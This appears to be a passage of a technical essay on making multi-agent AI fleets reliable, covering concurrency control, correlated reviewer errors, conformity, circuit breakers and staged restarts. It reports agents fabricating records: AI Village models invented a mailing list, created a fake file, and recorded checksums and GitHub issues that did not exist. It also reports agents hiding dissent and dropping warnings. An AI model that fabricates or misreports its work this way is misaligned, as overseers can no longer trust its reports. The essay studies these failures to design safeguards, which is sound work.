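An update is lost when two agents read the same record, both change it, and the later write erases the earlier one. Suppose the shop's board lists servers 3 and 7 as under repair. A network worker reads the list and adds server 9. A database worker, which read the list before that change, adds server 12 and saves "3, 7, 12". Server 9 is no longer on the list, so a billing worker may start sending payments through it. Neither writer gets an error message. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one record with no protection, and some of their work disappeared silently in all 20 trials.

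The usual remedy is a version number. Each worker submits its change together with the version it read, and the store accepts the change only if that version is still current. If the list was at version 5 when both workers read it, the network worker's change makes it version 6, and the store rejects the database worker's change. The database worker then reads the list again and saves "3, 7, 9, 12".

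Khan extends the check to the other records that an agent read before writing. In his example, one agent changes the description of a shared database from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others are writing a conversion script and tests for PostgreSQL. Nobody else has changed the script or the tests, so the system detects the conflict only if it also checks the database description, which both agents had read. It then rejects both writes. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies the same rule to files and returns the current contents with each refusal, so the agent can retry from there.

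The store can check only the reads that go through it. In Khan's main test, 26.1% of the references agents made in a step matched a request to the store in that step. The agents often relied on text already in their contexts. Keeping a record of each agent's requests for a whole session helps, but Khan estimates that this still covers less than 70% of the reads that mattered.

A refusal also costs an agent more than it costs ordinary software, because the agent may have to repeat minutes of model calls. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten runs of each pair:

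| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 1.5 times | 13% of runs ended correctly |
| Locks: an agent reserves the records it uses until it finishes | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run, in which each agent waits for the other |
| Check at the end, and start again after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per run and 1.83 times the tokens |
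| Notify the affected agent | 1.4 times | About 95% of runs ended correctly |

The last method, the paper's own, ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, the lower-ranked agent gets a notice, judges whether the change matters, and repairs only the work that depended on it. In the case of the bad image, agent B corrected one setting 6.4 seconds after agent A's repair, whereas starting again took about 29 seconds. Without the ranking, two agents that each react to the other's changes could keep correcting their work forever.

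In five of the 100 runs, the agent received the notice and wrongly decided it was irrelevant. The agents ran on a small model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and a stronger model may judge better. Lyu and colleagues also chose task pairs that would conflict, so uncoordinated agents in ordinary work should do better than 13%.

Keeping every agent's contribution can be worse than losing some. When Khan's agents wrote a document together, a language model acting as judge found contradictions in every run if the system kept all their changes, and in 85.6% of runs if later changes overwrote earlier ones. A list of servers under repair can include every agent's additions, but if two agents disagree about why the checkout is slow, someone has to choose between their explanations.

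### An invention that becomes a fact

Version numbers and staleness limits compare a record with other versions of itself, so they do not show whether it was ever true. AI Village, a public experiment, shows how far a false record can spread. Its agents use models from several companies and run for about two hours a day. Each has its own computer and writes its own long-term notes, and they all share a chat. In May 2025 they set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

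AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how OpenAI's o3 model invented a mailing list of 93 people. o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, but Sonnet instead created an empty file named as an export of it. The file could be mistaken for a real list that had lost its contents. Four agents spent four days trying to recover them, although several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 then tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venues that the agents had contacted.

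AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an LLM-written timeline that may contain errors, adds that o3 reported checksums for files that were not there. It also reproduces a message from Adam, who had set the agents' goal, about sign-up responses the agents believed they had lost. He thought one agent had made up the responses "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

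That probably explains why the corrections had so little effect. People made them in the chat, while the false claim stayed in notes that each agent reread in later sessions. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how repeated summaries drop a claim's origin and leave only the conclusion, which the next agent takes as given. Some invented details begin as placeholders. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that o3 got stuck setting up an account and proposed a made-up name and password. Once an agent saves such details to its notes, nothing marks them as invented.

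The problem continued after the weaker models of 2025. AI Digest reports that around day 357 of the project, agents repeatedly recorded GitHub issues they had never created, and the fleet had to check which of more than 30 attempts to contact outsiders were real.

All four agents got the claim from o3, though their notes could be mistaken for four independent sources. The shop's board could show when entries share an origin by requiring each one to name the tool or person it came from and the time of the observation. Xie and colleagues' filter similarly tracks the origins of claims in messages. A correction should also go wherever the false claim is stored. In AI Village, that would have meant deleting the empty file and replacing the claim in each agent's notes with an entry such as "no mailing list exists, confirmed by Adam".

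### Actions that cannot safely run twice

Even an accurate record may not show whether an agent's last action went through. If a billing worker gets no reply to a refund request and sends it again, the customer may get two refunds. Programmers avoid this with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same whenever a program repeats the request. The payment company stores the key with the result. When a request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result without processing the refund again.

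Someone has to decide which requests count as the same, and in ordinary software a programmer does this while writing the refund function. Shaikh and colleagues found that the method worked on their platform for attempts to recover from a failure, the one kind of action whose variants the programmers had listed in advance. The platform records the failure and the chosen remedy in a table that accepts no duplicate rows, so the same recovery cannot start twice.

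The duplicated events that made a correct component fail its test came from an action that had no key because nobody had listed it. The platform protected files, because each agent worked on a private copy and a crashed run left nothing behind. But this protection didn't cover package installations, database writes, scripts that ran after a file was saved, or paid calls to model providers. Restarting an agent from a saved point doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent may choose different actions the second time.

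The harness could compute a key from the content of each action. Shaikh and colleagues have specified a record of this kind but not built it. Their platform's existing identifiers include the transaction number, so the same change made in two transactions gets two identifiers, and the platform cannot recognise the duplicate. Leaving the number out could block legitimate repeats. For example, a customer who returns two identical lamps from one order is owed two identical refunds, but a key based on content alone would block the second.

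For refunds, the billing lead can avoid both errors by creating the key, for example "order 4711, first lamp", when it delegates the task. The lead stores the key outside the worker's context so that a replacement worker can use the same one.

### Undoing a half-finished change

Some jobs consist of several actions, and a failure partway through leaves the earlier ones in place. Locking every record until the job is complete would hold up the other agents. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a solution for long database jobs. They split a job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on up to *T*ₙ, and let other work run in between. Every step except the last has a compensating step, *C*₁ for *T*₁ and so on, which undoes its effect. The system then guarantees that either all the steps run, or the completed ones run and their compensations follow in reverse order:

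*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose the shop wants to move the checkout to a new database server, and the third step of the move fails. The servers share a pool of storage with 1,000 GB free.

| Step | Action | Free storage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Start server 14 | 1,000 GB |
| *T*₂ | Reserve 200 GB for it | 800 GB |
| | Another worker reserves 100 GB for its own task | 700 GB |
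| *T*₃ | Send the checkout's traffic to server 14; the network tool refuses | 700 GB |
| *C*₂ | Release the 200 GB | 900 GB |
| *C*₁ | Shut down server 14 | 900 GB |

*C*₂ adds 200 GB to the current figure. Restoring the figure from before *T*₂ would erase the other worker's reservation. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of airline seats, where cancelling a booking must subtract one from the current count because other passengers have booked in the meantime.

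The worker should confirm that *T*₃ has failed before it undoes anything. If the network tool had timed out instead of refusing, the traffic might already have moved, and *C*₁ would shut down a server that customers were using. If the cause of the refusal has passed, the worker can instead retry *T*₃ and keep the first two steps.

Other agents can see a saga's partial results. Until traffic moves to server 14, it looks exactly like the idle servers that the cost-cutting worker removes, so the board should mark it as part of an unfinished change.

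It is often too late to plan a compensation after the failure, because the step may have destroyed the information needed to undo it. In the system that Lyu and colleagues built, every tool therefore saves that information before it acts. For example, a tool copies a database before deleting it. The harness runs the undo script, so undoing a step does not depend on the agent's memory. During 71 server-repair tasks, the system created 12 tools that make changes, and all 12 had a working undo.

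Some actions have no compensation. Lyu and colleagues give the examples of emailing an outsider and making a payment. The system holds such an action back until all higher-ranked agents have finished. The shop can ask for its money back, but the recipient may refuse. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong company, nobody can make the company forget them. Within a saga, such an action can go last, because the last step needs no compensation. For example, the shop should email customers about the new server only after the traffic has moved. A job with two such actions has no safe order, since the second may fail after the first has gone through, so a person should approve the job before the first one runs.

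### What the board should decide

Most of these protections would not have caught the shop's wrong entry. The entry was minutes old, no other agent had overwritten it, and it came from a real monitoring tool. A saga would have let the fleet start the two servers again, but only after someone noticed the mistake. The hosting service's check of live connections would have stopped the shutdown, whatever the board showed.

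Mistakes spread through the board as fast as discoveries, and an error grows more easily when every agent reads every other agent's output. Removing the board would slow the whole fleet, so it makes more sense to limit what agents can do based on an entry alone. They can rely on the board to see who is working on which server, because a mistake there only wastes some effort. Before they stop a server, delete data or move money, they should query the system that the entry describes.

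## Supervision by layers built from the same model

A query to the hosting service is a good check on the status board because the service does not depend on any agent's judgement. Many fleets instead use agents to check other agents' work, with a lead reviewing its workers and the orchestrator reviewing the leads. If all of them run on the same model, each extra review catches fewer errors than expected from the number of layers.

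### A company chart filled by one model

Fleets have workers, managers, reviewers and chief executives because people already know how to describe these jobs. Separate roles also let each agent read less and let the harness give each role its own permissions. But review in a company works partly because the reviewer is a different person from the one who did the job, with different training, experience and sources of information. A reviewer agent that runs on the worker's model may differ from the worker only in its instructions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a reviewer, without an outside specification, checks the code against itself.

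People's errors are also less correlated with each other than models' errors are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models came from three companies, and the errors of copies of one model are probably even more correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and their errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and 0.6 between answers from different models.

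*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades a reviewer's independence from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls the reviewer, which components it shares with the agent under review, and whether that agent could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the shop's database lead reviews a worker's list by reading the status board, the review scores at or near the bottom on every point, because the same company runs both agents, they share a model, and the worker wrote the entry on the board.

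### What a third check adds

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together for one reason, which defeats redundancy. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a US nuclear safety study of 1975.

Suppose each check in the shop misses an error 10% of the time. If three checks miss errors independently, all three miss the same one with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all the checks share. With *m* for the miss rate, κ for the shared fraction and *n* for the number of checks, an error gets past all of them with a probability of about

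κ*m* + [(1 − κ)*m*]ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the error falls in the shared blind spot, where adding checks doesn't help. The second is the chance that every check misses it independently. With *m* = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, two checks miss 0.01 + 0.09², or 1.8% of errors, and three miss 0.01 + 0.09³, or 1.1%. The second check lowers the share of missed errors by 8.2 percentage points and the third by only 0.7, and even a hundred checks would still miss 1%.

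The formula applies when any one check can stop an error. If the fleet follows the majority of three checks, an error gets through whenever at least two of them miss it, which happens 2.8% of the time with independent checks and 3.3% with κ = 0.1. Letting one objection stop the work catches more errors but also stops more good work.

This is the standard model of common-cause failure, which Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to AI reviewers. It is optimistic in one respect, because it treats checks that share no component as independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on ordinary software in the 1980s. The 27 programs they compared, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so κ is above zero even for checks by different people.

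### How alike models err

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the larger set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

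Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the usual formula, *n* judges whose errors have correlation *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. These three are therefore worth 1.4, and at this correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8.

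A correlation can be turned into a shared fraction with κ = *r*/(1 − *m* + *rm*), which gives 0.59 for *r* = 0.56 and a miss rate of 10%:

| Shared fraction κ | Missed by one check | By two | By three | By any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.59 (as in the three judges) | 10% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The last row is a rough guide, since judging responses is a different task from finding errors in a fleet's work. The measured correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68, which puts the floor between about 4.5% and 7%. Even so, a shared fraction of a tenth looks too low for today's models, and if it is, the second check is worth much less than the first calculation suggests.

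Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number of problems. A fleet that sent one of these problems to all 67 models would have no right answer to choose from.

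### Reviewing one's own model's work

The calculation so far treats all errors alike, but a reviewer mostly sees errors that the worker's model tends to make. A reviewer running on the same model may be worst at finding those errors. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying a reviewer's catch rate by one minus the chance that it shares the cause of the failure. A reviewer that normally catches 90% of errors, but shares the cause of half of those it sees, would catch 45%.

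Review by the same model is still useful. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that when models were asked to review the security of 89 pieces of code they had written, all with proven security flaws, they recognised 70 as vulnerable. The models evidently had the knowledge but had not applied it while writing. A reviewer with a specific question, such as "does this list include any server with live connections?", may therefore catch an error that the same model has just made, if it can look up the answer.

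*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This comparison is among the most favourable in the data. Across the repeated runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than the writer's own model. Every pair missed more than two fifths of the planted errors.

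Adding reviewers also adds a step to combine their verdicts. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals and took a majority vote. On substances with several statements, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. It did much better than the weakest model, but nine substances are too few to separate it from the strongest. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculate that if the voting step itself failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. In the shop, the lead would combine the verdicts, and the lead is another copy of the same model.

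### Conformity and its remedies

Agents lose some of their independence when they see one another's answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 23 models answered questions alone, then again after being told that four peers agreed on a different, wrong answer. The models gave up 23% of their correct answers on broad-knowledge questions, 55% on hard science questions and 71% on short factual ones. In most of these cases, they switched to the peers' answer. The peers were scripted, so live agents may persuade one another more or less than this.

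Models gave way most when they could not check the answer themselves. The shop's workers cannot check whether server 12 is idle, so if two of them have read the false entry and the third doubts it, the third is likely to drop its doubt.

One remedy is blind voting, in which each agent answers before seeing the others' answers. This prevents conformity but does not remove errors the agents share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

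Blind voting also gives up what agents could learn from one another, which matters when each holds part of the evidence. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested teams on tasks of that kind. They asked each agent for its public answer and, in a separate query that promised secrecy, for its private one. Agents often disagreed in private and sided with the majority in public. In the accompanying model, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if the share of such cases stays below

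*g*/(*g* + *a*)

Here *g* is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, and *a* is the chance that an agent that sides with the majority in public also adopts the majority's answer in private. If both are 0.3, the team can recover as long as agents hide fewer than half of their disagreements. If *a* rises to 0.6, the limit falls to a third. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide fewer disagreements and increased the gain from discussion, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite.

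A dissenting agent helps if it is right. When one peer gave the correct answer, the models Hussain and Nielbo tested abandoned 15% of their correct answers on the broad-knowledge questions instead of 23%. A devil's advocate that disagreed with the group but gave a different wrong answer brought no reliable improvement. A standing "critic" agent will not always be right, so it is a weaker remedy than it sounds.

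The dissenter's group label also affects whether models follow a wrong majority. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models that they and their peers belonged to groups, such as "blue" and "green" or different model families. Models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when one member of the other group gave the correct answer. A correct member of their own group made no difference, whereas in Asch's experiments of the 1950s a single ally helped most people resist the majority.

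This weakens the case for simply mixing models. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models share few errors, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three judges from different companies scored 93.3% without any small models. The agent that combines the answers may also favour those from its own model. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a central agent agreed more often with the branch that ran on the same model as it did. Mixing models also doesn't help once all the agents rely on the same false record, as the models from several companies did with the invented mailing list in AI Village. If the shop mixes its reviewers, it should at least remove the model names from their reports.

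The strongest instruction to stand firm that Hussain and Nielbo tested helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct answers, but it also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. An agent that has only its own answer and its peers' answers cannot tell whether the peers are right. Asking models to reason before answering made them better at keeping correct answers, by 7.2 points, and at accepting valid corrections, by 9.6 points, but only on subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer for itself. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning could do harm over several rounds, because reasoning models adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only the evidence that supported their own position.

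*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports a method that seems to avoid this trade-off by adjusting how agents relate to one another during a debate. On school mathematics, the method cut the rate at which correct agents gave in to a wrong majority from 43.3% to 12.5%, and wrong agents accepted a correct majority more often. The test used one small model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

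### Warnings that fade on the way up

Conformity also affects reports to superiors. Suppose one of the shop's workers notices that the list of unused servers looks wrong. Its warning must go to the lead, then to the orchestrator, then to a person on call. If each of these three hand-offs succeeds 90% of the time, 73% of warnings (0.9³) reach the person. For 95% to arrive, each hand-off would have to succeed more than 98% of the time.

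A warning can disappear without anyone rejecting it. The lead may have two other reports that the servers are fine and mention only those. Or it may write "list checked, minor doubts", and the orchestrator may shorten this to "list checked". Wang and colleagues found many such cases in their failed runs, where an agent had the evidence against an error in its context and never mentioned it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found traces of the original view inside models that had given in to a majority, though the trace was faint in a Llama model that gave in 90% of the time. An agent may therefore have had a reason for doubt even when everyone is reported to agree.

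Copies of one model may drop the same warnings. If every warning that passes the first hand-off also passes the others, 90% arrive instead of 73%, but the lost 10% are always the same kind of warning, and resending them does not help. It is safer to take the model out of the hand-off. The worker marks a message as a warning, and the harness attaches it word for word to every report further up the chain, whatever the lead writes in its summary.

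### Beer's viable system model

The British management theorist Stafford Beer dealt with this problem in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). His viable system model describes what any organisation needs in order to survive in a changing environment. It has five functions, and each operating unit contains all five again on a smaller scale:

| Function | In the whole shop | In the database team |
|---|---|---|
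| Operations | The three teams | The three workers |
| Coordination, so that units do not obstruct one another | The status board | A list of which worker is changing which server |
| Control, including direct audits | The orchestrator | The lead, querying servers itself |
| Outlook on the world outside and the future | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Policy | The people on call | The lead, within limits set above |

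Repeating the structure lets the database team handle most problems without escalating them. Beer's layers repeat an arrangement of functions, but different people fill them, so repeating the structure doesn't require the same model in every position.

Beer added an alarm channel that runs from operations directly to the top, bypassing the layers between. He called its signals algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, because they indicate only that something is badly wrong or unusually good. An alarm can go first to the unit concerned, and go higher only if the unit doesn't solve the problem within a set time. Beer began to build such a system for Chile's state-owned industries in 1971, but the coup of 1973 ended the project, so it provides little evidence about how well the channel works.

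In the shop, a direct channel that works 90% of the time would raise the share of warnings that arrive from 73% to about 97%, provided that the two routes fail independently. It would not have helped with the wrong entry if workers raised alarms only when they had doubts, because the first worker had none. The harness should therefore also raise alarms based on measurements, such as a fall in completed checkouts. That alarm would have paged a person soon after the first shutdowns, whatever the agents believed, and a count of checkouts doesn't fail for the same reasons as a language model. It would sometimes be false, for instance on a quiet public holiday, and people start to ignore an alarm that is false too often. Giving the responsible lead five minutes to respond would filter out some false alarms.

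### The manager in Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI agent supervised by another agent running on the same underlying model. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claudius into discounts. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week and to which Claudius had to report.

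Under Cash, the manager agent, Claudius's discounts fell by about 80%, and it gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole price of a sale, so Cash changed the form of the generosity more than its amount. The two agents also sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions.

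The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of the manager. Claudius had moved to newer models and received better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. A separate agent for designing clothing and other merchandise also worked well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of tasks. Because Anthropic made these changes over the same months and had no comparison shop, nobody can say how much each contributed. Staff were also trying to trick the agents, which most managers' subordinates don't face every day.

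Anthropic attributes Cash's weakness as a manager to its sharing many of Claudius's blind spots. In one case that closely fits this explanation, an engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds. The contract would have broken a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures, and the deal stopped only when another staff member pointed this out.

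## Stopping, isolating and restarting a fleet

The onion contract was only a draft, so one remark ended it. The people on call at the online shop have a harder job because agents have already acted on the wrong entry before anyone notices it. Two database servers are off, two others get no traffic, and the billing workers keep restarting payment servers. Someone has to cut off the part doing harm, decide how much to cut off, stop the agents in a safe order, correct the records and let the agents back. Ordinary software can take the first step within seconds, without waiting for an agent or a person.

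### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a switch between a caller and a service that cuts the connection after a set number of errors. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes it as a program with three states:

| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker counts recent failures | Too many failures within a set period open the breaker and start a timer |
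| Open | It fails at once and never reaches the service | The timer runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few trial calls go through | One failure opens the breaker again; a set number of successes in a row closes it and resets the count |

Suppose the shop's harness puts a breaker between the three billing workers and the customer database. It opens after five failures within a minute, stays open for 30 seconds, and doubles that time after each failed trial. Each worker calls the database every ten seconds, and the database is down from 9:00:00 to 9:03:00.

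| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Three calls fail |
| 9:00:10 | Two more fail, and the breaker opens for 30 seconds |
| 9:00:40 | One trial call fails, and the breaker opens for a minute |
| 9:01:40 | One trial call fails, and the breaker opens for two minutes |
| 9:03:40 | Trial calls succeed, and after three in a row the breaker closes |

Seven calls reach the broken database instead of 54, but the workers can't use it until 40 seconds after it recovers.

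Breaker settings made for ordinary software don't suit agents. A Microsoft .NET library keeps a breaker open for five seconds by default. An agent often takes longer than that over one step, so the breaker would already be half-open when the agent's next call arrived, and would refuse almost nothing. Microsoft also lets an open breaker return a default value instead of an error. That works for a web page, but an agent may mistake an old number for a current one and not notice the fault. The harness should return a plain refusal that gives the reason and the time of the next trial.

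Each database server also needs its own breaker. With one breaker for all four, failures on one server would block calls to the three healthy ones. A person should be able to force any breaker open or closed.

The wrong entry would not have tripped the breaker, which counts failed calls. The monitoring tool returned its false list as a success, and all 54 repeated calls by the checking agent that Shaikh and colleagues described also counted as successes. The half-open test has the same weakness, since a worker with false information can complete a trial call without an error.

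To catch silent faults, a breaker has to count something other than errors. If the database team normally shuts down one server a week, the harness could allow one shutdown an hour and block the next until a person approves it. In the shop, this would have blocked the second shutdown and brought in a person, saving one of the two servers. Before such a breaker closes, the harness should test the worker on a task with a known answer. For example, it could give the worker ten servers whose condition the hosting service has just confirmed, and let it back only if its list matches the service's.

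### Partitions

A breaker reacts to a failure, whereas a partition limits in advance how much capacity one failure can use up. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, shows why this matters with the example of a service that has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second and answers each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests begin to hang until they reach their time limit of 100 seconds. Fifty more hang every second, so after 100 seconds the hanging requests would need 5,000 threads. They take up nearly all of the 1,000, and 80.4% of requests fail, although only 5% were hanging.

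Google suggests returning errors early, setting time limits closer to a request's normal duration, and capping the share of threads that any one client can hold, for example at 25%. If that cap applied to the hanging requests, they would hold at most 250 of the 1,000 threads, leaving at least 750 for the healthy requests, which need only 95.

Agents in a fleet compete for model calls. Suppose the shop's provider allows 20 calls at once, and the billing lead starts 20 helpers to find out why payments are failing. The orchestrator then cannot make the call it needs to stop them. Limiting each team to five calls at once and reserving five for the orchestrator prevents this, but it slows busy teams on ordinary days because they cannot borrow another team's idle calls.

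Partitions should also cover updates. Google lists new versions and changed settings among the triggers of cascading failures, especially when they reach many machines at once. The shop could give a new model to the network team first and to the others a week later. But a partition of this kind limits only the use of resources, so it doesn't stop a false entry on the status board from spreading.

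### One branch or the whole fleet

Stopping the database team's agents doesn't stop the database servers, so billing can continue as long as no server fails. The network workers depend on the team more directly, because they route traffic using its entries.

| What stops | Agents | Main cost | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker that wrote the entry | 1 | No search for idle servers | The database lead or the harness |
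| The database team | 4 | No agent repairs databases or copies customer records | The orchestrator or a person on call |
| The database, network and billing workers | 9 | No agent moves traffic or repairs anything | The orchestrator or a person on call |
| Everything | 13 | People have to watch every server themselves | A person on call |

Stopping only the first worker achieves little because its entry stays on the board. Stopping the database team prevents further shutdowns, but the network worker keeps withholding traffic and the billing workers keep restarting servers.

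Suppose stopping the database team costs 2 a minute, stopping everything costs 10, and a fault that has spread beyond the team costs 100. If *x* is the probability that the fault has already spread, stopping only the database team costs 2 + 100*x* a minute on average, so the full stop is cheaper when *x* is above 8%. Twelve other agents can read the board, so the shop should stop everything first and release the teams one by one as people rule them out. During a big sale, a full stop might cost 60 a minute. The threshold then rises to 58%, and it makes more sense to begin with the database team.

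The calculation leaves out any harm that stopping itself causes. During a YouTube outage, Google took a risky step to reduce the load, which did not fix the problem and set off a cascading failure. Its engineers concluded that the risk of a remedy should match the severity of the outage.

A narrower option is to withdraw a permission and leave the agents running. If the hosting service refuses all shutdowns and restarts, the worst of the damage ends at once, and the network workers can still move traffic. Any agent could trigger this freeze, as sailors on an aircraft carrier may halt flight operations, but only a person could lift it. A person should send the order for a full stop straight to the harness, because the orchestrator may be the part that failed. The database lead can't judge its own team well because it reads the same false entry.

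### A safe order for stopping and repairing

The freeze comes first to gain time. The stop signal used for orphaned agents then passes down the layers, so that no new agent starts during the shutdown and workers finish or undo what they have begun. Workers whose tasks can wait, such as those looking for idle servers, stop first. Google likewise advises switching off data-copying and statistics jobs during an outage. The network workers that keep the checkout reachable stop last, after a person has taken over their task.

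Automatic repair can also keep a failure going. Google describes a service in which half of the programs are still starting up while the other half are so overloaded that a health check is about to kill them. Switching off the check for a while may let the service settle. Google distinguishes between checking whether a program responds at all and checking whether it can handle a certain kind of request now, which are often combined. Only failing the first check should lead to a restart. The shop's billing workers saw payments fail, which is a failure of the second kind, and restarted payment servers that were working properly.

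Repairs to the records should begin where the error started. The people on call ask the hosting service about the four servers, correct the entry, and then look up which agents read it and what they did next. They restart the two stopped servers and restore traffic to the other two. If they restarted the servers before correcting the entry, the cost-cutting worker could shut them down again as soon as it was running again.

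*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. The correction has to reach every copy of the error, as with the invented mailing list in AI Village, so an agent that has read the false entry should restart with an empty context.

### Why a restart can bring the system down again

Retries are the most common cause of a second collapse. They multiply across layers, as restart limits do in a supervision tree. In one of Google's examples, three layers of software above an overloaded database each make up to four attempts, so a single user action can produce 64 (4³) attempts on the database.

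When a worker fails, its lead may also reword the instructions or give them to another worker, and a retry counter may miss these attempts because each looks like a new request. The harness should therefore count attempts per task and allow retries at only one layer.

Retries can make an overload steadily worse even in a single layer. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later on top of the next 10,100, so it rejects 200, then 300. Google recommends waiting longer after each failure, adding a random delay so that callers don't return together, and limiting retries, for example to 60 a minute for each program. Once a program reaches its limit, it stops retrying failed requests.

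Reducing the load a little rarely ends such a failure. If a service worked at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000, reducing the load to 9,000 will probably not help, because most of its servers are down. If a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. When every server crashes as soon as it starts, Google suggests removing the original cause, letting in perhaps 1% of the traffic until most servers are healthy, and then raising the load gradually. The gradual increase also gives the servers time to refill their caches of recent results, which save repeated work.

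An agent that restarts with an empty context is like a server that restarts with an empty cache. If a fleet of 1,000 agents restarts at once, each agent rereads 50,000 tokens, and the provider allows five million tokens a minute, the reading takes at least ten minutes. During that time the provider refuses many calls, and each refusal may cause a retry.

The shop can avoid this by bringing its agents back in stages. One network worker returns first, with read-only permission, and a person checks its findings against the servers. The rest of that team follows with its usual permissions, then the billing workers with a limit of one restart each, then the database team. The cost-cutting worker comes last because its task can wait longest. If a stage goes wrong, only the agents that have just returned need to stop again. Google likewise advises finding the cause before restarting servers, trying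 the restart on a few first, and going slowly.

### Testing whether the fleet is ready

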